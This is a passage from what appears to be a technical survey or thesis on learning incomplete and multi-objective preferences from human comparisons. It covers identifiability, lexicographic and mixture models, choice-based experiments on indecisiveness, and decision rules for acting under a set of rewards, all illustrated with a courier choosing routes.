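Giving "incomparable" a constant score keeps the loss convex. Bianconi tried this and found that the model becomes Bradley-Terry with ties, except that the tie is called "incomparable". Like the similarity model of Xu and colleagues, it can leave two routes unranked only if their total rewards are nearly equal.

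The thesis fitted this convex model and two non-convex ones to 5,000 simulated comparisons and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Each model scored between 0.003 and 0.005 on data from its own kind of expert. On data from the two non-convex experts, the convex model scored 0.079 and 0.135, while the two non-convex models stayed below 0.009 on each other's data.

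In the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, only the "incomparable" answers make the loss non-convex. With two objectives, the square root is proportional to |δ₁ − δ₂|, which is linear once we know which objective favours the first option more. The learner can therefore solve one convex problem for each consistent set of these orderings across the data and keep the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of these problems grows only polynomially with the number of comparisons. Drago and colleagues leave three objectives as an open problem.

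### How many comparisons the learner needs

The bounds assume that utilities are linear in k known features of a trajectory, such as the number of visits to each place. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the learned model predicts every answer with the right probability. If the learner finds the best fit to N comparisons, the error is at most about

$$R\,\Lambda\,d^{3/2}\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_0)}{N}},$$

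up to logarithmic factors. R bounds the model's parameters, Λ bounds the difference in features between two trajectories, and δ₀ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons.

If the learner reaches only a local minimum, the bound has a second term that is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable" and does not shrink as N grows. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose preferences are the most incomplete.

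The problem may be smaller in practice. In one of Bianconi's tests, a simulated expert labelled all 44,850 pairs of 300 trajectories on a small grid. Ten training runs ended with losses between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7, which suggests that the local minima they reached were about equally good. The runs may still have found different rewards, because quite different rewards can give exactly the same loss.

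### A set of possible sets

The logarithm of the probability of "first" divided by that of "second" equals the sum of the differences, so unlimited answers reveal the total utility up to a constant that is the same for every trajectory. The learner can discover more about the objectives only from the "incomparable" score, which depends only on how unevenly the differences are spread. It therefore cannot detect any change to the utilities that preserves both the total and this spread.

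Drago and colleagues proved that there are no other ambiguities if the comparisons are varied enough. (With k features, this takes at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences, or 325 for 25 features. One of them must also appear at two different sizes, so that the learner can separate β from real conflict.) How much stays open depends on the number of objectives:

| Objectives | Total utility | Conflict between objectives |
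|---|---|---|
| One | Known | None |
| Two | Known | Known up to scale and the objectives' labels |
| Three or more | Known | Known up to scale and a continuous family of rotations and reflections |

The scale of the conflict between objectives is unknown because doubling the conflict and halving γ leaves every score the same. Suppose one courier has speed and safety as objectives, with γ = 0.42. Another has the two rewards of courier I as objectives, 0.8 × speed + 0.2 × safety and 0.2 × speed + 0.8 × safety, with γ = 0.71. Both pairs of objectives add up to speed plus safety. The objectives in the second pair differ from each other only 0.6 times as much, but the higher γ makes up for this, so the two couriers give every answer with the same probability.

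Yet the two pairs of objectives have different unanimity orders. Route C is safer than route A but slower, so neither ranks above the other on speed and safety. Under courier I's two rewards, C scores 7 on both, while A scores 3.2 and 6.8, so C ranks above A.

With three objectives, the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows γ. Suppose one route scores 3 points higher than another on speed and the same on safety and comfort, a difference of (3, 0, 0). Subtracting each objective from two thirds of the total gives three new objectives, under which the difference is (−1, 2, 2). The total is still 3 and the sum of squares is still 9, so the spread and all the answer probabilities are unchanged. But the first route, which was better under the original objectives, is now unranked against the second.

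This is partial identifiability again, but for sets of rewards. Unlimited data leave a class of sets that fit, rather than a class of single rewards, and each set has its own unanimity order. If one route is a point better than another on all three objectives, it ranks higher in every set that differs only by such a rotation or reflection. If it is 3 points better on one objective, 3 points worse on another and equal on the third, the two routes are unranked in all of these sets. The pair in the example is ranked in some of them but not in others, so the learner does not know whether the pair is incomparable.

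One order is the same for every set in the class. If β = 0, consider the pairs for which "first" is at least as likely as "incomparable". For two objectives, the formula for the scores makes this a unanimity order in which the weight on the first objective ranges over

$$\frac{1-\sqrt2\,\gamma}{2}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt2\,\gamma}{2}.$$

For speed and safety with γ = 0.42, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. For courier I's own two rewards with γ = 0.71, the range is 0 to 1. Both give exactly courier I's order. With three objectives, the weights fill a disc centred on equal weights, and rotating the disc about its centre leaves it unchanged. The answers therefore determine which pairs the person tends to rank, but not the objectives behind the ranking.

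The number of objectives, d, is also an assumption, fixed before learning starts. Finding the smallest d that can represent a partial order is NP-hard even when the order is known.

### From learned rewards to policies

A planner can find good policies by maximising weighted sums of the learned objectives, using different weights. The policy for equal weights is always correct because it depends only on the total. For other weights, the result depends on the ratio c between the person's true γ and the value the learner fixed.

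Suppose the courier's objectives are speed and safety, and the true γ is 0.42. If the learner fixes γ at 0.71, c is 0.6 and the learned objectives are courier I's two blends. Trying every weight on these blends covers only true weights on speed from 0.2 to 0.8. Every policy found this way is best for some true weights, but the planner may miss the best policy for someone who cares only about speed.

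Setting γ too low is worse. When γ is 0.28, c is 1.5, and one of the learned objectives is 1.25 × speed − 0.25 × safety. Between two equally fast routes, a planner that maximises this objective will choose the more dangerous one. Drago and colleagues therefore assume in their theorems that the learner's γ is at least as large as the person's.

Under that assumption, all the policies found for two objectives are optimal for some true weights, and if c = 1 the planner finds all such policies. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle. Weights inside the largest circle that fits in the triangle, about 60% of its area, always give Pareto-optimal policies. Weights outside the circle may not, because an unknown rotation can turn them into negative weights on a true objective. Another policy could then improve all three objectives at once by up to a quarter of the largest range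 of any objective. If c is at most 1/2, no other policy can improve all three, but the planner explores a much smaller range of trade-offs.

These results assume unlimited data. For a finite sample, Drago and colleagues also derive a bound, which they describe as loose, on how far the policies for weights inside the circle can be from Pareto-optimal. Its main term shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The term from local valleys doesn't vanish as N grows.

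A small simulation shows the difference between two and three objectives. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid for 20 steps at a time. One objective rewards it for reaching the bottom-right corner, another rewards it for staying near the top row, and a third penalises it for being on squares next to two obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated expert who followed the model exactly answered 5,000 comparisons. The learner used the true γ.

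With the first two objectives, the learner recovered the corner reward almost exactly and got the right row-to-row pattern for the top-row reward. With all three, some of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two objectives, and the top-row objective also rewarded the bottom-right corner. An unknown rotation would produce this kind of mixing. The expert was simulated, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence that real people's answers follow the model.

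More informative questions can remove the ambiguity. Drago and colleagues describe studies in which people make a separate comparison for each objective, such as the helpfulness and the harmlessness of a chatbot's reply. They also describe a study in which Mu and colleagues tell the expert which weights to use. Both approaches require someone to name the objectives in advance, and the second also requires people to apply numerical weights in their heads.

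### Weighting the objectives before answering

Several other models contain more than one reward, but the rewards play a different role. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) assumes that a person combines the objectives using hidden weights, then picks one option according to the Bradley-Terry model. Since a weighted sum ranks all the options, no pair can stay unranked for this person.

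Cherukuri and Lala prove that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights to within ε grows in proportion to d/ε², and that no method can avoid this growth. The proof relies on fitting a logistic regression to the differences in the objectives' returns, so the learner must know those returns. Answers to two-way comparisons alone reveal only the weighted sum. For example, a courier who weights speed and safety equally gives the same answers as one whose single reward is the average of the two.

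The output is a cone of possible weights, and the unanimity order over that cone can leave pairs unranked. In the model, a single set of weights governs the person's preferences, so these gaps represent the learner's uncertainty. The paper's training objective instead counts one option as preferred if at least one set of weights in the cone favours it. If the cone covers weights on speed from 0.2 to 0.8, this rule ranks A above B and B above A.

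### Lexicographic rewards

A person can have several objectives without trading them off. Under a lexicographic order, they compare options on the most important objective first and use the next one only to break ties. A courier who puts safety first will take the safer route, however slow it is.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn rewards ranked by priority from pairwise choices. Earlier methods started with a list of attributes and learned their order of priority, while theirs also learns the reward functions. One of the paper's applications is inspired by cancer treatment, where doctors want a treatment that works but has few side effects.

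Real people ignore small differences, so each reward rᵢ has a threshold εᵢ. The probability that x is significantly better than y on that reward is

$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i)}},$$

where a larger αᵢ means more consistent judgments. If neither option is significantly better, the model moves on to the next reward. Take a threshold of 1 and αᵢ = 3 for both objectives. The half-point advantage of A+ over A on safety is then insignificant about 81% of the time, and speed decides.

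If two options do not differ significantly on any reward, the person is indifferent between them, so this model has ties but no incomparable pairs. Courier I cannot rank A and B, but in this model the objective with the higher priority determines their ranking.

The thresholds can make strict preferences cyclic, which no preorder allows. Suppose safety comes first, the threshold is 1 and the person makes no errors. Three routes have (speed, safety) scores of X = (9, 1), Y = (6, 1.8) and Z = (3, 2.6). X and Y differ by less than 1 on safety, so speed decides and X beats Y. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z is 1.6 points safer than X, so Z beats X. Hüyük and colleagues do not assume that the observed preferences are transitive, so their method can fit such data, but its output may not be an order.

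### Mixtures of people

When several people answer, a learner can fit a mixture, in which each answer comes from someone with one complete reward. Suppose half the couriers give speed a weight of 0.8, the other half give it 0.2, and all follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Overall, they choose A over B 50% of the time and A+ over B 51% of the time. Courier I would choose at nearly the same rates by tossing a coin whenever forced to choose between incomparable routes.

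In the mixture, however, a pair such as A and B can be unranked for the group even though each courier has a firm preference between them. If one of these couriers answers the same question twice, the answers will match about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a single courier who tosses a coin. As with complete rankings, detecting this difference requires data labelled by person.

The two cases are still mathematically similar. Drago and colleagues point out that one person's objectives play the same role as the annotators in a group, with the Pareto rule replacing unanimity. A method that treats groups of annotators as separate objectives can therefore compute a sensible order for all the groups together.

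### Choosing every acceptable option

A person can choose every acceptable option from a menu instead of comparing two options and labelling the result. A choice function gives the options the person would keep from each possible menu. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how to learn several hidden utilities from such data. If the person is offered two options and keeps both, the pair stays unranked because neither option is better than the other under all the utilities.

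In their example, each option is a number between 1 and 9, and a person has two hidden utilities. When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, which is better on both utilities. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both, because each is better on one utility (5.2 has utilities of 9.1 and 8.9, and 6.8 has utilities of 9.5 and 3.1). For each utility, the learner starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. It then rules out utilities that contradict the choices, such as those under which one kept option beats another on both utilities. After 100 choices, the estimates had recovered the shapes of both hidden utilities.

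As with error-free comparisons, the choices show which option is higher but not by how much, so they determine each utility only up to an increasing transformation.

Choices from larger menus contain information that choices from pairs lack. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules a person with several utilities might follow. One keeps every option that no other option beats on all utilities, and the other keeps only the options that are best on at least one utility. The rules always agree on a menu of two, barring exact ties, but they can differ on a menu of three. Suppose the utilities are speed and safety, and the menu consists of routes A, B and C, where C falls between A and B on both. The first rule keeps all three routes, while the second drops C because it is neither the fastest nor the safest.

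A person may also keep two options because they are too similar to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold, much as Xu and colleagues do, but they distinguish it from true incomparability, which comes from having several utilities. For any single pair, though, the person keeps both options in either case. Their method for several utilities also assumes that no two options have equal utility. If a courier keeps two routes that are equally good in every respect, the learner can explain this only by inferring utilities that rank the routes differently, or by treating the choice as noise.

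This posterior, like one over partial orders, separates incomparability from the learner's uncertainty. If the model is right, the probability that the person does not rank A and B is the share of posterior samples in which the person keeps both. It would approach 1 as courier I went on keeping both routes, but would fall towards zero after the first few choices of a courier with one firm but unknown preference.

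## Telling incomplete preference from the learner's uncertainty

A courier who keeps both routes when offered A and B may have no ranking of them, or may have one and not know it yet. A learner looking at an unranked pair therefore has three possibilities to consider:

- The person ranks the pair, and only the learner doesn't know how.
- The person's values and the facts determine a ranking, but the person hasn't worked it out.
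- There is no ranking to know.

Courier U has one definite weight on speed and is in the first state. Courier I has two rewards with no exchange rate between them and is in the third. Someone new to the city could easily be in the second.

### Gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Indecisive tastes give the multi-utility representation described earlier, with one probability distribution over how the world might be and a set of utility functions that must all agree. A person with indecisive beliefs has one utility function u but a whole set M of distributions, and ranks x at least as high as y exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every one of them:

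$$E_p[u(x)]\ge E_p[u(y)]\ \text{ for every } p\in M.$$

Suppose route A, previously (8, 2), now crosses a bridge that may be icy, and its safety score is 0 with ice and 6 without. The newcomer gives speed and safety equal weight, so A is worth 4 with ice and 7 without, while B = (2, 8) is worth 5. A is the better route if the probability of ice is below 2/3. The newcomer thinks this probability is between 50% and 90%, so they can't rank the routes until they check the bridge for ice.

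Courier I knows that the probability of ice is exactly 2/3, which gives A its usual average safety score of 2. Looking at the bridge doesn't help this courier choose between A and B. Under weights on speed of 0.2 and 0.8, A has returns of 1.6 and 6.4 with ice, and 6.4 and 7.6 without it. B has returns of 6.8 and 3.2, so with or without ice, B is better under the first weight and A under the second.

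New facts therefore close some gaps and leave others open. But the distinction between beliefs and tastes doesn't quite match the one between unknown and missing rankings. Someone who has never ridden on a fast road may not know how much they will mind the danger, which is a gap in tastes that a test ride could close. The economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from unresolved conflicts of value, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) recall in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*.

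### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is ever in the last state. Some think that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and that people who can't say which are just ignorant. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), objects with the case of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant coffee doesn't taste better to them than the tea either. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they could be missing. This seems a good reply for drinks, but a weaker one for careers or countries, since nobody choosing between those knows what both would be like.

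Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that such options are still comparable. A very slow version of route A, with scores of (2, 2), is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Suppose its speed then rises to 8 in tiny steps. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B must be comparable too. An obvious objection is that similar reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

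John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), thinks the resemblance to heaps is the whole explanation. He holds that "better than" is vague, and that it is neither true nor false that routes in the middle of the series are better than B. Under what he calls the collapsing principle, A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A but not false that A is better than B. This rules out a zone of true incomparability with blurred edges, because any route on the blurred upper edge would meet the condition and so be better than B. Sharp edges seem implausible, so Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

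A common way to model vagueness is to list every acceptable way of making a word precise. Suppose each precise meaning of "better" corresponds to a weight on speed. Then A is definitely better than B when it is better under every acceptable weight, which is the unanimity order again. The dispute between Broome and Chang therefore makes little difference to a learner, since courier I has no hidden answer on either view. It matters much more whether the courier is ignorant, because more information or thought could help an ignorant courier.

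### The small-improvement test in choice data

In the small-improvement test, a slight improvement to one of two tied options should settle the choice between them. Applying the test to behaviour requires a definition of a tie that mentions only choices. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices can distinguish the two conditions in the title, contrary to a common belief among economists that preferences revealed by choices must be complete. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extended the idea to people who choose differently on different occasions:

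1. The person strictly prefers x to y if they choose x every time from that pair.
2. If they sometimes choose each, x and y are tied provided that they have the same record against every other option z. Either both always beat z, or neither does, and either both always lose to z, or neither does.
3. If the records differ, the person is indecisive between x and y.

A+, which is half a point better than A on both scores, always beats A. If A+ beats B only some of the time, A and B have different records against A+, so they aren't tied.

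Menus of three give a second test. Someone whose choices vary only because of ties satisfies what Ok and Tserenjigmid call the stochastic β-axiom: if x is sometimes chosen over y, and y is sometimes chosen from a larger menu that contains both, then x is sometimes chosen from that menu too. Courier I sometimes chooses A over B, but when offered A, A+ and B together, sometimes chooses A+, sometimes B and never A. This violates the axiom, so ties alone can't explain courier I's choices.

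Courier I does satisfy a weaker condition, the stochastic Condorcet axiom. If x is sometimes chosen over every option that the person ever takes from a menu, the axiom requires x to be sometimes chosen from that menu too. It doesn't require this of A, because A is never chosen over A+. Ok and Tserenjigmid combined each axiom with a second condition, that an option sometimes chosen from a menu is also sometimes chosen from any smaller menu containing it. They proved that choices satisfy the β-axiom and this condition exactly when they are consistent with a complete preference and random tie-breaking. Choices satisfy the Condorcet axiom and this condition exactly when they are consistent with a preference that may be incomplete and a random choice among the options that nothing else beats.

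Whether two options count as tied depends on which other options the learner has tested. If it has tested only A and B, the definition counts them as tied, because there are no choices involving a third option that could distinguish them. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) clarifies that labelling ties this way places no further restriction on the choices themselves. A learner that never offers anything like A+ is therefore following a convention when it reports a tie.

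The definition also ignores how often the person chooses each option, so a single slip can change the result. If courier I picks A over A+ once in a thousand choices, A+ no longer counts as strictly better. A Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of choosing anything, so they pass the test for indifference between all options. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time, which looks much more like a strict preference with a few mistakes than like a tie. They regard their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A learner has to use the frequencies to do better.

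### Forced choice with a varying weight

Benavoli and colleagues offer a model of what people with several utilities do when they have to choose. Each time, the person settles on some weight for combining the utilities and picks the option with the higher total. They can't apply the same weight consistently, so the model draws a new one for every choice from a distribution with mean t. For two utilities ν₁ and ν₂, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which x exceeds y on each. If the weight doesn't vary too much, the probability of choosing x is approximately

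$$P(x\text{ over }y)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where τ is approximately the standard deviation of the weight and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The numerator is the average advantage of x. The denominator measures how much that advantage changes as the weight varies.

Suppose the two utilities are speed and safety, and the weight on speed has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost every draw then falls between courier I's two weights, 0.2 and 0.8.

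| Choice | Advantage in speed, safety | Average advantage | Standard deviation | First route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 6, −6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| A+ or B | 6.5, −5.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 66% |
| A+ or A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

The courier takes A+ over B whenever the weight on speed is above 5.5/12, or about 0.46, which happens 66% of the time. The courier would not take A over A+ at any weight. To beat B 95% of the time, A would have to improve by about two points on each score.

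A single utility with the same amount of noise in every choice cannot produce this pattern. If A and B each win half the time, they must have the same utility. A+ then exceeds both by the same amount, so it must beat both equally often. This holds for any model in which the choice probability depends only on the two options' utilities, including the Boltzmann model.

The difference is large enough to detect with 20 answers to each question. A typical courier of this kind would choose A+ over A all 20 times and A+ over B 13 times. If the two questions had the same error rate, all seven exceptions would fall on the question about B only 0.4% of the time.

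### One utility with uneven noise

The same formula can also describe complete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues point out that its numerator is the difference in a single utility, the weighted average of ν₁ and ν₂, and that its denominator can be read as noise that depends on the pair being compared. A courier with a fixed weight of 0.5 would give exactly the same answers if their judgments had a standard error of 1.2 points when comparing A or A+ with B, and none when comparing A+ with A.

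Such uneven noise is quite plausible. The courier can see that A+ beats A on both scores without weighing one against the other, but comparing either with B means trading six points on one score for six on the other. On this reading, the courier prefers A+ to B and chooses wrongly 34% of the time.

More forced choices of the same kind cannot show whether the person's preferences are incomplete. Suppose that whenever x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x also beats z at least half the time. The learner can then assign utilities in that order and choose a noise level for each pair that reproduces every frequency exactly. Answers from the random-weight model always meet this condition, because the option with the higher average utility wins more often. To rule out a single utility, the learner needs an independent reason to limit how much the noise can differ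 between pairs.

Deliberate experimentation is another explanation. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider people who know what they like best but occasionally try something else. A courier who ranks A+ first and the other two routes tied for second might sometimes try B but never choose A when A+ is available. The pattern in the table fits their definition of choices compatible with experimentation.

A population of decided couriers, each with a fixed weight, can also match it, as with the earlier mixtures of people. If the weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 50% of the couriers will choose A over B and 66% will choose A+ over B.

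Labelling the answers by person makes it possible again to distinguish this population from a single courier whose weight keeps changing. Any decided courier who takes A over B has a weight above 0.5 and so also takes A+ over B, which means nobody in the population chooses A over B and then B over A+. A single courier who draws a new weight each time gives that pair of answers 17% of the time. Asking the same question twice also helps, since this courier repeats the answer to "A+ or B?" only 55% of the time.

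### Questions that allow delay

Repeated answers can show that a person is unsettled, but not whether they have a ranking and made mistakes or have no ranking at all. Letting people postpone the choice or select several options gives them a way to express which is true. A small charge for postponing makes the answer more informative, since someone who is indifferent would gain nothing by paying it. The table shows how people in each state typically behave.

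| State | Repeated forced choices | Pays to postpone | Effect of new facts or more thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the ranking | Mostly the same | No | None needed |
| Has a ranking but doesn't know it | May vary | Often | Can settle the choice |
| Has no ranking | May vary | Sometimes | May leave the choice open |

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) built the small-improvement test into such a design, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe. Subjects could commit immediately to a lottery or to a sum of cash, or keep both available and choose a week later. The prizes were slightly higher if they committed immediately. Someone indifferent between the original lottery and the original cash should take either improved version, because each is better than anything available after the delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted a choice to wait as a sign of incomplete preference.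 But someone who expects to work out their preference within the week also has a good reason to wait.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both paying one of the same two amounts. Subjects could also let a random device decide. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of them did so more than once. Cettolin and Riedl argue that this is incompatible with models of complete preferences in this series of choices. Their reasoning is close to the small-improvement test, because someone who is indifferent at one point in the series should have a clear preference at the next.

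The main rival explanation is that some people like randomising. In a follow-up experiment, about half of those who repeatedly used the random device were never willing to pay a small amount for it, and about a third were always willing. Cettolin and Riedl interpreted the first group as indecisive in their beliefs and the second as having a taste for randomisation. In experiments on delay, by contrast, paying for more time suggests that the person isn't ready to choose.

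In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles and let them leave pairs unranked. They estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and based payments on those estimates. About 40% of subjects left at least one pair unranked, though not often. Subjects with precise beliefs were about as likely to do this as those with imprecise ones, and subjects also did it when the odds were known, which suggests that the gaps came more from tastes than from beliefs. However, subjects may also have left pairs unranked because it was a convenient way to let the researchers' estimate decide.

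#### Headphones and the cost of waiting

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with five sets of headphones chosen to be similar in price but hard to compare. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two to five sets. Some had to choose from every menu, while the others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the program picked one menu at random for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four received the headphones. Winners who had postponed the choice from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

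The analysis covered 282 people. Among those free to postpone, 35% did so at least once, and these people postponed at nearly half the menus on average. Of everyone free to postpone, 71% made choices that contained no contradictions, compared with 57% of those who always had to choose. Results from a questionnaire on indecisiveness fit this pattern. Among people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. Among those who could postpone, the figures were 72% and 78%.

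Part of the overall gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who were consistent on the same menus, which reduced the difference between the groups from 14 percentage points to about 4. In another experiment, with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference in consistency between the groups.

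They also tested a model in which people choose an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpone. Among people who postponed, this model with incomplete preferences fitted better than a complete ranking for 81% and fitted perfectly for 30%. One person chose set v from a menu of v, w and y, and set z from a menu of z, w and y, but postponed when v and z appeared together. Someone who ranks v and z above w and y, but not against each other, would do the same.

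But people can also postpone for other reasons. The first experiment included menus with a single set of headphones, where there was nothing to compare, yet 58 people postponed on at least one of them. Some may have disliked the product, misunderstood the rules or just wanted to put off deciding. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people from the analysis, leaving 86 in that group, though the main results were statistically stronger when they were included.

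Subjects may also have postponed choosing because they wanted more information. In the first experiment, they could try the headphones before their final choice, and in the second they learned nothing new. They postponed about as often in both. This suggests that information wasn't the main reason, but postponing was cheaper in the second experiment, which may have hidden a difference. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponement alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

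#### Gift cards and several choices at once

Postponing a choice shows hesitation but doesn't let a person report a tie. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) therefore let people select as many options as they liked. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Each subject made 50 decisions from menus of two to four pairs. In one treatment subjects had to select at least one pair, and in the other they could postpone at a cost of 30p if that menu came up for payment. Every subject received a prize, and the analysis covered 273 people.

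Gerasimou compared each person's record with three models:

- Under utility maximisation, the person has a complete ranking and selects everything tied for best.
- Under undominated choice, the person's ranking is incomplete, and they select everything that no other option beats.
- Under dominant choice, the ranking is also incomplete. The person selects the options at least as good as all the others, and postpones if there are none.

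Under dominant choice, the learner can tell directly whether two options are tied or unranked, because the person selects both if they are tied and postpones the choice if they are unranked. Under undominated choice, the person selects both in either case, so the learner has to compare how the person chooses between each of the two and other options, as Eliaz and Ok did.

About 55% of the subjects made choices that at least one of the models came close to explaining. Utility maximisation fit best for 33% and one of the incomplete-preference models for 22%. In a December 2024 version of the paper, which has almost identical shares, Gerasimou reports that nearly 80% of the well-explained subjects were indifferent between at least two options. Nearly two thirds of those with incomplete preferences had both ties and gaps, as the models define them. This is the most direct evidence so far that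 people's choices can be used to tell ties from gaps.

Still, the incomplete models have many more ways to fit a noisy record. Six options have 4,683 possible complete preorders and 204,844 incomplete ones. A criterion based only on closeness of fit could classify some people as having incomplete rankings when they have complete ones but make errors. Gerasimou estimates that another 10% of subjects either satisficed, choosing anything good enough, or preferred to randomise.

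Subjects postponed 12% of decisions on menus of two but only 4% on menus of four, which counts against the idea that they postponed because long menus overwhelmed them. The drop doesn't fit dominant choice very well either. Under dominant choice, someone with two unrelated rankings of the options chooses only when both have the same favourite. That happens in half of the menus of two but only a quarter of the menus of four, so this person should postpone more often on longer menus. Many subjects may have dealt with a hard choice by selecting several options instead of postponing.

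### Preferences that form during questioning

All of these tests assume that the person's ranking, or lack of one, exists before the first question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments in which stated preferences depended on how the researchers asked. In a choice procedure, people pick one of two options. In a matching procedure, they fill in a missing number to make the two equally good. Psychologists found that the two procedures produced systematically different answers, for example when people compared programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. Describing the same options in different words can also change what people prefer.

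Suppose a courier says that a route with a safety score of 2 would need a speed of 7 to be as good as B. Route A has that safety score and a speed of 8, so it should be better than B. If the courier then chooses B over A, the matching answer implies a weight on speed of about 0.55, but the choice implies a weight of at most 0.5. A learner that used only matching or only choice would infer a definite weight and not detect the conflict.

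AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong concludes from such problems that eliciting a person's reward partly constructs it. His 2019 research agenda on combining a person's preferences into a utility function starts from partial preferences, which are limited comparisons that people make in their heads between particular imagined situations. These can contradict each other, change easily and leave unfamiliar cases undecided. Whoever combines them has to decide which to trust and how to fill the gaps, so the resulting utility function depends partly on those decisions.

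The headphones experiments contain a possible example. For people who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that these people were learning their own preferences by thinking about them. They may equally have made up a rule early on and then followed it. Either would make later answers more consistent, but only in the first case did people already have preferences to learn.

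An experimenter could test this by varying the opening questions. If couriers whose first questions draw attention to speed end up with a different stable weight from those whose first questions draw attention to safety, the questions helped create the weight. If both groups reach the same weight, it probably existed already.

A defender of the single reward can reply that one reward plus some error, whatever its origin, predicts people well enough. The headphones experiments support this well for forced choices, since removing an average of 0.88 of each person's 26 choices was enough to make the rest fit one complete ranking. The gift-card data support it less. The corresponding figure there was 10.8 out of 50, although selecting several options at a time leaves more room for inconsistency.

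The reply is also weaker when people can postpone choosing. When the models had to explain postponement too, a complete ranking failed on an average of 4.84 of the 26 headphone menus per person, compared with 2.00 for dominant choice with incomplete preferences. The median was one menu for both models. A single ranking therefore fits a typical person about as well as incomplete preferences do, but it fits the minority who postpone often much worse.

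Good predictions also don't determine which choices are mistakes. The courier with a changing weight and the courier with one utility and uneven noise both choose B over A+ 34% of the time, but only the second is making a mistake by doing so.

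## Choosing an action when the rewards in the set disagree

A learner that plans the courier's trips has to pick a route even when the rewards in its set disagree about which route is best, so it needs a decision rule as well as the set.

### Five decision rules

Suppose again that the weight on speed is 0.2 or 0.8. The choice is between A = (8, 2), B = (2, 8) and a compromise route C, which now scores (4.5, 4.5) instead of (7, 7). Five common rules are:

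- Expected value: pick the option with the highest average return, weighting each reward by its probability.
- Worst case: pick the option whose lowest return under any reward in the set is highest.
- Minimax regret: an option's regret under a reward is how far its return falls short of the best available return under that same reward. Pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- E-admissibility: keep every option that is best under at least one reward in the set.
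- Maximality: keep every option that no other option beats under every reward.

The table uses even odds on the two weights.

| Route | Return at 0.2, 0.8 | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6.8, 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | No | Yes |

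Route C is the best choice under the worst-case and minimax-regret criteria, but not under expected value. It is maximal because no single route beats it under every weight, but it is not E-admissible because under each weight at least one other route beats it.

If the learner can toss a coin between A and B, its expected return is 5 under either weight, which is higher than C's under both. The largest regret of the coin toss is 1.8.

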